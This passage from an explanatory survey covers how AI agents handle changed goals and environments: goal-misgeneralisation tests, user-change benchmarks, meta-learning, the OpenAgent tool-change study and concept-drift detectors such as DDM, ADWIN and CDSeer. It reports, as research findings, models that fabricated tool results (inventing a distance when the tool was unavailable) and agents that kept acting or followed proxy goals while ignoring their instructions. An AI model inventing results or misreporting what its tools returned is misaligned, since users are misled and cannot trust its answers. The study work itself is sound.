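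It is too early to apply these numbers to larger systems. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and at most two stages, and trained each agent only once. Their agents generalised more by shape than by colour, as this kind of image network is known to do. The model also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may fail for more complicated goals. Still, when a model is retrained for a new goal, a smooth reward curve is no evidence that the new goal has replaced the old one. In some runs, reward did not fall at all when the goal changed, because the new object shared a feature that the agent already pursued.

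### Announced changes of goal

A language-model agent's goal is usually text, so a user can change it mid-task with a new message. The agent then has to drop the parts of the old goal that no longer apply and keep the rest.

Rana, Man and colleagues (2025), in *AgentChangeBench*, tested this with 315 customer-service tasks in banking, retail and air travel, in which a simulated customer moves through a sequence of goals. The benchmark has four measures:

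- *Success* is a weighted average of correct actions (45%), compliance with expected behaviour (30%) and communication (25%).
- *Efficiency* combines the share of tool calls that run successfully with the share that have valid parameters.
- *Redundancy* is the share of tool calls that repeat recent ones unnecessarily.
- *Recovery* counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool and achieves the goal.

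The models tested are now old. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. A change counts as recovered if the agent acknowledges it and does not transfer the customer to a human, even if the agent does not achieve the new goal. Claude had a higher success score than GPT-4o (69.9% to 59.5%) despite its lower recovery rate. On the new retail tasks, 89% of GPT-4o's tool calls were redundant.

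Tests from 2026 measure the effect of a change more directly, by comparing accuracy after the change with accuracy when the same final task is stated at the outset. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) had simulated users reveal details gradually, correct them and switch tasks, twice each. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics and from 86% to 80% on software repairs, though the latter is a difference of only three tasks out of 50. Switching tasks lowered mathematics accuracy the most, with two switches alone reducing it to 87.5%, while two corrections left it at 97.0%.

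*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests models on dialogues in which the user replaces or withdraws requirements. It includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change the grade. All eight models did much worse after these dialogues. Claude Opus 4.7 completely solved 59% of tasks when given the final request at once, but 18% after the dialogues with the most changes. The changes lowered scores more than the length of the dialogue did. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for a dialogue without changes, and 0.469 for a dialogue of the same length with changes. These conversations contain far more reversals than most users would make, and the effect was weaker in a live environment with tools, where the changes lowered partial scores but not the share of tasks fully completed.

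Losing track of the current goal explains only part of the problem. When Tack and colleagues restated the full current request at every turn, GPT 5.5 improved from 65% to 75% on database queries with task switches, still short of the 80% it achieved with a single message. Zhang and colleagues also found that supplying the correct final requirements closed less than half of the gap. The outdated text remains in the conversation and apparently still influences the answer. According to *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026), even a change the user mentions and then rejects can derail a task.

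Other tests change the request while an agent is working on it. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, sent new messages to web-browsing agents about 60% of the way through a task. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about half the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Comparison agents that never received the message almost never succeeded on tasks where it corrected the request, but often succeeded where it only withdrew a detail. Success after a withdrawal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has registered the change.

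*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) compared versions of tasks that gave the final information at the start with versions that gave outdated information and corrected it later. Across 15 open-weight models and 24 tasks, the correction turned 52 successes into failures and 20 failures into successes, a net loss of 32 successes across 360 model-task pairs. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of these reversals are due to chance.

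Agents may also act without using the goal. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded tasks and told the agents they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol kept acting in 81% of its responses in a simulated household and 95% in a simulated shop. In the household, it almost always acted when the preceding steps suggested an obvious next one, such as putting down an object it had just carried to a shelf.

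As with the robot arms that ignored their instructions, the likely cause is that the preceding steps in the training examples can be enough to predict the next action. Liu and colleagues also replaced the task with a different, complete one for which the recorded action was wrong. Models generally became more likely to repeat that action as fine-tuning went on. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, but then put the phone in a drawer. Penalizing one model during training for becoming less sensitive to the task raised its average success in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%.

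### Rewards that change with the environment

In all these tests, somebody outside the agent decides what the goal is. In *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, Bailey (2025) instead let simulated creatures update their own reward functions from experience and expectation. Without anyone intervening to change the rewards, the population in a simplified ecosystem abandoned a behaviour that was rewarded at first but turned out to be harmful, did more of what was beneficial and responded appropriately to new items.

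This could help where a fixed reward becomes outdated, but the experiment had a clear standard for a good update, whether the creatures survived, and a delivery robot has no equivalent. If the robot revised its own reward when the clerk moved, it might end up rewarding itself just for reaching the desk, and its reward would stay high even if the clerk never got the parcels. The owner would still need to check separately that parcels reach the clerk.

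### Separating the goal from its proxies

A test for goal misgeneralisation starts with a list of what all the successful training episodes had in common besides the intended goal. The list should cover places, appearances, habitual sequences of actions and the goals of earlier training stages. For the robot, it might contain the desk and the yellow vest. The tester then separates each item from the goal in turn, leaving the others in place.

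| Test | At the desk | At the side door | A robot that goes to the wrong place is following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate the desk | Nobody | Clerk in vest | the desk |
| Separate the vest | Clerk without vest | Vest on a stand | the vest |
| Separate both | Vest on a stand | Clerk without vest | the desk, the vest or both |

The last test is necessary because an agent can combine several proxies. For example, a robot might choose by adding up three values: 0.3 for the clerk, 0.4 for the desk and 0.4 for the vest. It passes each of the first two tests because the clerk and one proxy together outscore the other proxy by 0.7 to 0.4. It fails the last because the two proxies together outscore the clerk by 0.8 to 0.3.

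A success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Agents that run to the end of a CoinRun level often hit the coin by accident. In a 2023 paper also called *CoinRun*, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper notes that the standard agent may just have been better at avoiding monsters and lava. Distinguishing these two rates with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 levels per agent. Recording where the agent goes when the goal and the proxy are in different places is usually more informative than counting successes.

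The tester also needs to check that the robot can reach the side door when the desk, the vest and the clerk are all there. If it can't, its failure in the other tests isn't evidence about its goal.

For an agent that takes instructions, the equivalent test is to stop it partway through a task, keep the history and environment the same, and replace the instruction with one that makes the expected next action wrong. The tester counts how often the agent takes that action anyway, then repeats the test with a blank instruction and with a requirement that the user has withdrawn. The tester can then train the agent on situations where it followed a proxy for the intended goal, but should hold some back for testing, because an agent trained on a test may have learned only to pass that test.

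## Training in varied environments before deployment

Training the robot with the clerk at a side door prepares it for one change that its developer anticipated. Developers can also vary many conditions at once during training, usually in a simulator, so that later changes are more familiar to the model. What the model learns from this variety depends on which conditions vary and on whether it can remember its earlier attempts.

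### One policy for many bridges

The simplest method is *domain randomisation*. The developer picks some properties of the simulator, such as friction, lighting or the reliability of a bridge, and sets a range for each. The simulator draws new values from these ranges for each training episode, and training searches for the policy with the highest average reward across these episodes.

Suppose crossing succeeds with probability 0.95 on a third of the simulated bridges and 0.5 on the others, and the robot can't tell them apart by looking. The average success rate is 0.65, so crossing is worth 0.65 × 20 − 8 = 5, less than the 6 for the long route. A robot without memory therefore learns the cautious policy of always taking the long route.

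The robot's caution depends on the mix of bridges. If half of them were sound, crossing would earn 6.5 on average, and the robot would learn to cross every time, including on weak bridges, where it earns only 2.

The developer also has to decide how wide the ranges should be. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) reports that when OpenAI trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube in 2019, the ranges started narrow and widened as the agent improved.

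Domain randomisation relies on deployment conditions falling within or close to the ranges chosen for training. If the agent cannot tell which conditions it is in, the method also relies on one way of acting being good enough for all of them.

### Learning to test the bridge

A robot with memory can do better, because it can find out which bridge it has. *Meta-learning* trains an agent so that it learns quickly in use. In the form most common in reinforcement learning, training repeats four steps:

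1. Draw a task and keep it fixed for several attempts.
2. Reset the world after each attempt, but leave the agent's memory as it is.
3. Adjust the weights to increase the reward over the whole series of attempts.
4. Clear the memory and draw another task.

An agent can discover something in an early attempt that raises its reward in later ones, so training encourages it to explore and to use what it finds. After deployment, the agent learns through its memory, so meta-learning is one way to produce in-context adaptation.

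Suppose the robot makes ten deliveries and the bridge, again drawn from a mix in which a third are sound, stays the same throughout. The robot can cross until the first failure and take the long route from then on.

| Policy over ten deliveries | Bridge at 0.95 | Bridge at 0.5 | Average in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the long route | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Always the bridge | 110 | 20 | 50 |
| Bridge until the first failure | 100 | 52 | 68 |
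| Best choice if the rate were known | 110 | 60 | 77 |

The first crossing is worth 5 on average, and the long route is worth 6. But one success raises the chance that the bridge is sound from 33% to 49%, which makes the next crossing worth 6.4. One failure lowers the chance to 5%. Testing the bridge is worthwhile only if the robot will use the same bridge for at least three deliveries. The rule isn't quite the best one, because after five successes the robot should keep using the bridge despite a single failure.

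This robot adapts, but it relies on two conditions that held for every simulated bridge. First, a bridge never changed during a series, so the robot does not return to a weak bridge and will not detect a repair. Second, a failed crossing meant losing only one delivery. If a real failure drops the robot into the river, it may not be able to attempt another crossing. Training could include repairs and falls into rivers, but only if the designers anticipate them.

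### Choosing the next training task

When a simulator can produce billions of tasks, most tasks chosen at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. An automatic *curriculum* therefore selects tasks that suit the agent's current ability, and an open-ended one keeps supplying new tasks as the agent improves. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), by a team at DeepMind, compares two such curricula.

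*No-op filtering* runs both the current agent and a policy that does nothing on each new task. The task enters training only if the two scores suggest that the agent can learn from it. *Prioritised level replay*, a practical method related to minimax regret training, trains the agent on an archive of tasks with high estimated regret. A new random task replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if the new task has higher estimated regret.

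For a robot that always takes the long route, regret is 0 on weak bridges and 5 on sound ones. This curriculum would show it sound bridges more often until it learned to try crossing. However, the curriculum only changes how often each task comes up, so it relies on the task generator already being able to produce something close to the changes that will matter.

### Changing goals and hidden rules in XLand

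The largest early test of this approach used XLand, a simulated 3D world in which Stooke and colleagues trained agents on about 700,000 games. Each task combined a landscape, a goal for every player and a set of other players. Goals were combinations of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The final agent earned at least some reward on every test task that a human could solve, and it could play hide and seek and capture the flag, neither of which it had trained on. Performance fell by about 65% when tasks were not chosen to suit the agent.

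Stooke and colleagues also tested changing the goal mid-episode, which had never happened in training. In 500 tasks, they lengthened the episode and changed the goal a third of the way through. The agent then did almost exactly as well as when the researchers reset its memory before it started the new goal.

The test was easy in some respects. Each goal was a single relation, and the other players did nothing. The agent also received its current goal as an input at every step, so each new goal replaced the old one, whereas an outdated request to a language model stays in the conversation.

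Other tests went beyond what the generator could produce, with mixed results. Training worlds always had a ramp to the upper floors. In a world without one, an agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues note that the throwing may have been a general habit when the agent had no clear course of action. Training worlds also never contained a place without a way out, and when a chasm lay between the agent and its target, the agent fell in and stayed there.

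DeepMind trained its 2023 agent, AdA, in an extended version of XLand in which the rules differ between tasks. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both may vanish and leave a purple cube. The simulator can hide some or all of these rules, so the agent has to discover them by trying combinations of objects.

AdA improved with repeated attempts on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. It kept improving when it had 13 attempts, although it never had more than six in training. Learning to adapt did not make its first attempts worse than those of an agent trained only for single attempts; the two performed equally well. Both curricula clearly beat random sampling, and prioritised level replay had the larger advantage when the agent had many attempts. Enlarging the pool of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion raised scores, especially on the tasks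 where agents did worst.

The team also compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks. AdA's median score rose about as quickly over successive attempts as theirs, though the players reported a lag in the controls that may have lowered their scores. People solved a few tasks that AdA could not. One of these required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand.

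### Tool-using language models

Developers have since applied the same idea to language-model agents, for instance by training on automatically altered terminal tasks. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of training under fixed conditions. In their OpenAgent study, they trained a 7-billion-parameter language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 software tools, which looked up phone numbers, coordinates and ticket prices. Each question took one to six steps.

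One copy of the model learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating recorded solutions. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and the right format. Lv and colleagues then changed the tools and tested both copies on 880 new questions.

| Change | Supervised fine-tuning, % correct | Reinforcement learning, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 91 |
| Synonym for a tool's name | 79 | 90 |
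| Random code for a tool's name | 65 | 86 |
| Familiar name, different function | 50 | 69 |
| Different discount in a price tool | 73 | 92 |
| Results in a new format | 82 | 90 |
| Error message, another tool available | 55 | 68 |
| Error message that names the replacement | 57 | 89 |
| Reversed dependencies | 40 | 44 |
| Medical tools instead of map tools | 59 | 88 |

For tests that changed one tool at a time, the figures are averages over those tools. They understate how much a change hurts performance, because many questions did not require the changed tool.

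The supervised copy tended to choose tools by their names and ignore what the tools returned. When a distance tool reported that it was unavailable, this copy gave a distance of 10,343.2 metres as though the tool had supplied it. This is probably because every tool call in its training data had succeeded, so it had never needed to use a result to decide whether to continue with its plan.

The other copy usually detected errors, and it switched tools when a message named the replacement. But when no tool could do the job, it often made up an answer. In one case it reported that the distance tool was unavailable and then assumed a distance of about 10,000 metres. Every training question had an answer, and it received no reward for reporting that it could not find one.

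Both copies of the model failed when the test reversed the dependencies between tools. In training, a name led to coordinates, coordinates to a phone number, and a phone number back to a name. The new tool descriptions gave the reversed order, but both copies often tried to follow the old one. Reinforcement learning had taught the model to react to individual changes, but the model apparently still treated the sequence of steps as fixed.

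Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training continues, but the decline is mainly relative. For example, on questions where the familiar distance tool had a new function, the accuracy of the copy trained by reinforcement learning rose from 50% to 68% during training. Its accuracy on unchanged questions rose even more, so the gap widened.

The researchers then repeated the supervised training with altered examples making up 30% of the data. Some had rewritten tool names and descriptions, some had unexpected messages followed by a suitable correction, and some had fatal errors followed by a refusal to answer. When a familiar ticket-price tool had a new function, the original supervised copy lost 50% of its usual accuracy, while the copy trained with altered examples lost 4%. The share of impossible questions that the model declined to answer rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The researchers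 also report large gains for redirected tools and reversed dependencies, but the paper's summary and detailed results differ on how badly the original copy did, so the size of those gains is uncertain.

Each type of alteration helped mainly with the problem it resembled. A model trained only on fatal errors refused 99.2% of impossible questions but still had large losses elsewhere. A model trained only on other unexpected messages refused just 1.7%, even though these messages also taught it to react to errors. The researchers did not use the exact test variants to generate the training alterations, but the two sets were similar in kind, and both included messages redirecting the model to another tool. The experiment therefore shows that easily produced alterations can fix a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of change that nobody anticipated.

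The model is small and old by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest agents of 2026. The same patterns appeared when Lv and colleagues replaced the simulated distance tool with a live driving-distance service and retrained both copies, so the failures were not just a product of the simulated tools.

### Knightian uncertainty

Every method so far requires someone to describe the variation in advance, even if only by writing the program that generates the tasks. *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson et al., 2025) argues that this leaves out an essential part of intelligence, the ability to cope with a future that differs in ways nobody has imagined.

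Lehman and colleagues take the idea of Knightian uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 separated *risk*, which people can measure, from *uncertainty*, which they can't. A bridge that fails on one crossing in twenty poses a risk, while the possibility that some invention nobody has thought of will make bridges useless is Knightian uncertainty. The distinction is controversial. Milton Friedman rejected it, arguing that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that people can't conceive of some events beforehand. A caveman, for example, could not have estimated when someone would invent the graphics processor.

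One criticism of machine learning is that the Markov decision process assumes the environment never changes. Researchers have relaxed this assumption in many ways, but each time they have to specify what may vary, such as the range of a transition probability, the amount of noise or the distribution of tasks. The experimenter therefore has to anticipate future changes, and the agent never has to learn to handle one that the experimenter missed.

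Training can even make an agent more fragile, because it rewards relying on anything that stayed constant during training. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an aeroplane that carries only enough fuel to reach its destination, which normally saves a little money but is disastrous when something unusual happens. Similarly, a robot that saves weight by carrying just enough charge for the bridge route would look best on every simulated trip, but it would be stranded the first time it found the bridge closed and had to turn back.

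They make a similar objection to meta-learning. An agent that is optimal for its training tasks only has to work out which familiar kind of task it faces and then apply a solution it already has. The robot that tests its bridge is such an agent. It can tell a sound bridge from a weak one, but its training never rewarded the ability to discover a third road.

Their evidence that greater robustness is possible comes from evolution. Zebra mussels reached the Great Lakes from Europe in the ballast tanks of ships and spread rapidly, although their ancestors had never lived there. Lehman and colleagues attribute such robustness to four features of evolution working together:

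- Lineages that can't survive new conditions die out, with no time limit on the test.
- Evolution keeps producing many different ways of living, each in effect a bet on the future.
- Every adaptation creates new situations for other species, and so new tests.
- Any part of an organism can change, including how it learns.

They call this strategy "diversify-and-filter", in contrast to the "anticipate-and-train" approach of most machine learning.

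The example from evolution is weaker evidence about a single agent than it looks. It describes mussels that survived, but doesn't show how many other species arrived in ballast water and died. The lakes may also have resembled the mussels' old home in every way that mattered to them. If so, the two environments were close to control-equivalent, and the mussels needed no special robustness. When some lineages do cope with something really new, most others often die out. Even trilobites, which lasted for more than 200 million years, eventually died out. The owner of one delivery robot can't accept that method, but a developer could use it in simulation by training many different robots and discarding those that fail on unusual tests. Lehman and colleagues suggest something similar.

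### Can broad training teach general ways of learning?

The opposing view is that an agent with enough varied experience learns general procedures that also work on unanticipated problems. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA as having acquired a general in-context learning algorithm. The objection to meta-learning shows only that training does not require such an algorithm. A network of limited size cannot store a separate solution for each of 25 billion tasks, so a procedure such as "try a combination, remember the result, then try another" may be the easiest thing for it to learn. That procedure could also be useful outside XLand.

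Lehman and colleagues accept that foundation models, which learn from very broad data such as much of the internet, are useful in many open-world situations. They think this is because most situations resemble something in the data when described abstractly enough. They expect models to fail where that resemblance ends, but they also say that the failures of current models change over time.

AdA's results are inconclusive because almost all its test tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as its training tasks. Its failures at the edges of that range, such as the chasm and the object that had to serve as a tool, fit the view of Lehman and colleagues. The improvised ramp fits the other view, but it is a single case and may have been partly luck.

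A better test would leave a whole kind of change out of training. Developers could train several agents, each on a larger set of tasks than the last, with nothing irreversible in any of the tasks. People who had no part in the training would then write tasks with chasms, glue and fragile objects. If broad training teaches general ways of learning, the most broadly trained agents should improve fastest over repeated attempts at these tasks. If Lehman and colleagues are right, broader training should help mainly on tasks that the generator could have produced. The speed of improvement matters more here than the first score, because an agent's old behaviour may happen to suit the new task.

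The OpenAgent experiments include a small version of this comparison, with mixed results. Training only on rewritten tool names and descriptions also reduced the reported loss on reversed dependencies from 28% to 11%, although no training example contained reversed dependencies. But after the same training, only 2.1% of impossible questions were refused.

The test is harder to run on large language models because it is difficult to tell which kinds of problem their training data leave out. One way around this is to use benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions. Developers could also train models only on text written before a certain year, then test them on kinds of work that people invented later. Lehman and colleagues propose making time part of the training too, by presenting data in the order in which people produced it and keeping the competing models that cope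 best with each new period.

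## Detecting a change and finding its cause

A change can make a deployed model inadequate, no matter how varied its training was. To detect such a change, a maintainer can monitor the model's inputs, predictions and errors, and the results of its actions.

| Signal | When it arrives | Can reveal | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | Covariate shift, broken sensors | A new relation between the same inputs and the outcomes |
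| Predictions | At once | Shifts that alter the model's answers | Old answers that are now wrong |
| Errors | When correct answers arrive | Anything that makes the model wrong more often | Changes in cases that nobody labels |
| Results of actions | After each action | Changes to the route in use | Changes to other routes, changes of goal |

Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, compare the two signals that researchers use most, a model's errors and its inputs. Errors measure performance directly, but tracking them requires labels, and they fluctuate by chance. Monitoring inputs requires no labels and can reveal a shift before performance falls, but it produces more false alarms. For example, in the 590,000 card transactions that Dasari (2026) analyzed in *When to Retrain*, 190 of the 428 inputs shifted significantly between the first and second halves of the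 data, yet fraud detection did not get consistently worse. According to *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), detectors that use no labels also miss changes in P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome given the inputs, unless the inputs shift too.

### DDM and ADWIN

Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), introduced the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which compares a model's running error rate with its lowest level so far. Let p be the share of errors in the first i cases, and let s = √(p(1 − p)/i) be the standard error of that share. After each new case, once there have been more than 30, DDM takes these steps:

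1. Update p and s. If p + s is lower than ever before, store the two values as p_min and s_min.
2. If p + s ≥ p_min + 2s_min, give a warning and start saving cases.
3. If p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min, declare a change and train a new model on the cases saved since the warning.

If the error rate falls back before reaching the third step, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose the delivery robot has crossed the bridge 400 times with a steady failure rate of 5%. Then p_min is 0.05 and s_min is 0.011, so the warning level is 0.072 and the drift level is 0.083. If every other crossing now fails, DDM gives a warning after about 10 crossings and declares a change after about 20. The new model would then have only the ten or so crossings since the warning to learn from.

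DDM averages over the model's whole history, so a long good record slows it down. ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007) introduced in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, instead keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length. It splits the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and it tries many such splits. It declares a change if the error rates of the two parts differ by at least

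√( ½ · (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) · ln(4n/δ) )

where n = n₀ + n₁, and δ limits the probability of a false alarm at each step. ADWIN then drops the oldest results until no split shows such a difference. The window therefore grows while conditions are stable and shrinks after a change.

The next table gives the approximate number of crossings each detector needs, with δ = 0.002 and failures arriving exactly at their average rate.

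| Change in failure rate | DDM | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50%, after 400 crossings | 20 | 37 |
| 5% to 50%, after 4,000 crossings | 60 | 40 |
| 5% to 20%, after 400 crossings | 65 | 2,600 |

ADWIN's delay in detecting a change hardly depends on how long the model performed well beforehand, but the delay is very long when the change is small. Common software uses a variant of the test that accounts for the variance of the results and detects small changes sooner.

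In the original tests of DDM, a decision tree learned a rule that was then reversed. Its final error rate was 49.0% without the detector and 8.1% with it. DDM also raised no alarms on census data that should have been stable. But seven of the eight artificial streams changed abruptly, which is the easiest kind of change to detect. The evidence for newer detectors is also limited. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) points out that researchers test detectors almost entirely on synthetic streams because nobody knows the true times of change in real data.

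Dasari's experiments show that the same detector can be too slow on some data and too sensitive on other data. Under gradual drift, a fixed model's errors clearly rose, but ADWIN used only 30% of its permitted retrainings. On the fraud data, it used all of them on false alarms before the supposed change in 51 of 54 settings. Dasari attributes the false alarms to the rarity of fraud, which made the errors volatile. Fraud may also come in bursts, which could change the true error rate, and ADWIN's limit on false alarms applies only while that rate is constant.

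### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the owner uses a simpler rule and checks each block of ten crossings, raising an alarm if three or more fail. The table shows how often this rule and two alternatives would raise an alarm in one block.

| Failures needed for an alarm | Failure rate 5% | Failure rate 20% | Failure rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 8.6% | 62% | 98.9% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 32% | 94.5% |
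| 4 or more | 0.1% | 12% | 82.8% |

With a threshold of three, a sound bridge causes a false alarm about once in 870 crossings, which most owners could accept. The alarms in the 20% column are a bigger problem. They are correct, because the bridge has deteriorated, but crossing is still worth 8 and the long route only 6. If drops to 20% are three times as common as drops to 50%, about half of the alarms in the first block after a drop will come from a bridge that the robot should keep using. A robot that abandoned the bridge after every alarm would lose 2 per delivery in these cases.

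More data would separate the two cases. If the owner waited for 40 crossings and required 13 failures, the rule would raise an alarm 4% of the time at a failure rate of 20% and 99% of the time at 50%. But on a bridge that fails half the time, the 30 extra crossings would cost the owner 120 in earnings. As a compromise, the owner could sensibly use the quick rule to start an investigation and the slower one, or an inspection of the bridge, to decide about the route. Dasari similarly notes that a detector tests whether the errors have changed, which doesn't settle whether retraining is worth its cost.

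### Delayed labels

So far, the owner has learned of each failure immediately. Suppose instead that the owner learns of a failure only when a customer complains, after the robot has made another 200 deliveries. When the bridge starts to fail, the next 200 results the owner receives are all from before the change. DDM would then need about 220 crossings instead of 20 to detect the change, at a cost of 880 instead of 80. A more sensitive detector could reduce only the last 20 crossings, because the other 200 are due to the delay in reporting.

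*DT-GOL* (2026) calls this period the "blind adaptation zone". Error-based detectors fail during it, and models that update continuously have no current labels to learn from. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) adds that the evidence for a model's adequacy loses value during the wait even if nothing changes, and loses it faster when there is drift.

Labels may also arrive sooner for some cases than for others. If customers complain about broken parcels within a day but take a week to confirm intact ones, the first results will make the robot look worse than it is. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) treats this as selection bias, which affects any error rate calculated only from the labelled cases.

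*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy only up to the most recent labelled case and checks the inputs on current data. The input checks can detect a broken sensor immediately, but they can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs, such as a bridge that has rotted.

### CDSeer

When experts can label cases on request, the main difficulty is how many labels they must provide. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a detector designed for this situation, partly for use at the telecoms company Ericsson. CDSeer works with any type of deployed model because it uses only the model's inputs and predictions.

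CDSeer trains a second model, the inspector, on recent data. It groups the latest 1,000 cases into clusters of similar inputs, and an expert labels one case from each cluster. CDSeer keeps the 15 most recent labels and spreads them to nearby unlabelled cases, which gives the inspector enough examples to train on. An ordinary error-based detector then monitors how often the inspector's predictions differ from the deployed model's, as if this were the error rate. After a change, the inspector learns from a mixture of old and new labels, so its predictions should start to differ from the deployed model's more often.

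Pham and colleagues tested it on a month of Ericsson router data in which equipment upgrades had caused two known changes. They compared it with ECHO, an earlier detector that also requests labels, and with the Page–Hinkley test, a standard error-based detector that received every label.

| Detector | Alarms that were correct | Changes detected | Cases labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page–Hinkley | 100% | 50% | 100% |
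| ECHO | 14.3% | 100% | 48.1% |
| CDSeer | 71.4% | 100% | 0.6% |

CDSeer needed labels 80 times during the month, compared with 22,459 times for ECHO. But CDSeer's results depended on its settings. With a window of 500 cases, all its alarms were correct, but it detected only 60% of the changes.

The saving in labels is convincing, since CDSeer needed labels for less than 1% of cases on every dataset. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The router data contain only two changes, and on two synthetic streams 48% and 62% of the alarms were correct. On three real streams where the times of change were unknown, the researchers used the Page–Hinkley test's alarms as the standard, and only 15–30% of CDSeer's alarms matched them. Some of the unmatched alarms may have marked real changes that the test missed.

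CDSeer also relies on similar inputs having the same label, which can fail near a sharp boundary such as the freezing point on the bridge. It reduces the number of labels needed but doesn't shorten the wait for them. That wait is short when an expert can label an example by inspecting a router, but a lender can't find out whether a borrower will default next year until then.

### Corrupted data

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes how an alert in a production system can lead to an investigation, a repair of the data pipeline or retraining. The choice between repair and retraining matters because corrupted inputs can raise the error rate just as drift does. If the robot's moisture sensor sticks on "wet", the robot will take the long route on every trip. Retraining could teach it to ignore the sensor, and it would keep ignoring the sensor after someone replaced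 the part. Sadeghian and colleagues define corruption as a fault that changes the recorded inputs but not the relation the model should learn, so adapting to it is a mistake.

A single stream of readings often isn't enough to tell a change in the measured quantity from a change in the sensor's bias. Klymenko (2026) gives a short proof in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*. Each reading is the sum of the true value, the sensor's bias and random noise, so the readings have the same distribution whether the true value or the bias rises by a given amount. No test on these readings alone can tell which one rose better than chance. The main exception is a jump too fast to be physically possible, such as a tank that appears to fill in a second.

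A second, independent measurement can resolve the ambiguity. In Klymenko's simulations of a water tank and a heated vessel, the software detected 207 slow sensor drifts from one channel but attributed only 2 of them to the sensor. With another channel that measured how fast the true value was changing, it attributed 198 of 213 to the sensor. Frozen, missing and exactly repeated values were easy to identify even with one channel. For the robot, a rain gauge or a person with a towel could provide the second measurement.

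Sadeghian and colleagues check each input for missing values, frozen readings and unusual averages or variances. They also check the typical change between successive readings, because a fault that shuffles readings can leave the average and variance unchanged. On flight data, these checks caught 99.9% of blatant corruption, in which random values replaced the real ones. They caught only 0.5% of subtler corruption designed to evade them, in which some values were in the wrong units and others were missing. This corruption still raised error by 4.1 percentage points, and the drift detector ADWIN took 4,167 cases to detect it.

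The same experiments complicate the advice not to retrain. The researchers' full system, which can also roll back a bad update, scored about 302,000 on the subtly corrupted stream, measured as correct predictions minus small penalties. Retraining at every ADWIN alarm scored 327,000, and it also did better on the blatantly corrupted stream. Sadeghian and colleagues attribute the gap on the blatant stream partly to their system's smaller training sets and partly to the type of model, and both factors also apply to the subtle stream. The corruption also lasted until the end of each stream, so the retrained models never had to adjust to a repair. Retraining on a faulty sensor's data can be the right response if nobody is going to fix the sensor.

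### Re-testing abandoned options

A robot that has stopped using a bridge that fails half the time collects no more data about it. If someone repairs the bridge, the robot keeps taking the long route and loses 5 on every delivery.

Unless it is told about the repair, the robot can discover it only by trying the bridge. While the success rate is still 0.5, each trial costs 4 on average, the difference between 6 and 2. One success is weak evidence of a repair, since half of all crossings succeed even on the unrepaired bridge. Suppose the robot makes up to five trial crossings in a row, stops at the first failure, and resumes using the bridge only after five successes. It would wrongly resume using an unrepaired bridge 3% of the time and correctly resume using a repaired one 77% of the time. On an unrepaired bridge, a round of trials costs about 7.75 on average, because most rounds end early.

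The best interval between rounds depends on how likely a repair is. If the chance is one in 1,000 per delivery, a round every 50 deliveries or so is close to optimal. The combined loss from the trials and the delay in noticing the repair is then about 0.35 per delivery. The trials are a waste if the owner has no plans to repair the bridge or the robot is about to be retired. They are also a bad idea if a failed crossing could destroy the robot, and an inspection is safer then.

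Likewise, a robot on a sound bridge would have to give up 5 per trial to find out whether someone had shortened the long route. Its owner could avoid this loss by checking a map or getting reports from another robot.

### A diagnostic order

After an alarm, the maintainer or an agent that adapts by itself has to find the cause. Language-model agents often fail to do this. It makes sense to check the data first, because every later comparison relies on them. Klymenko's software also checks for missing and repeated values before looking for a real change.

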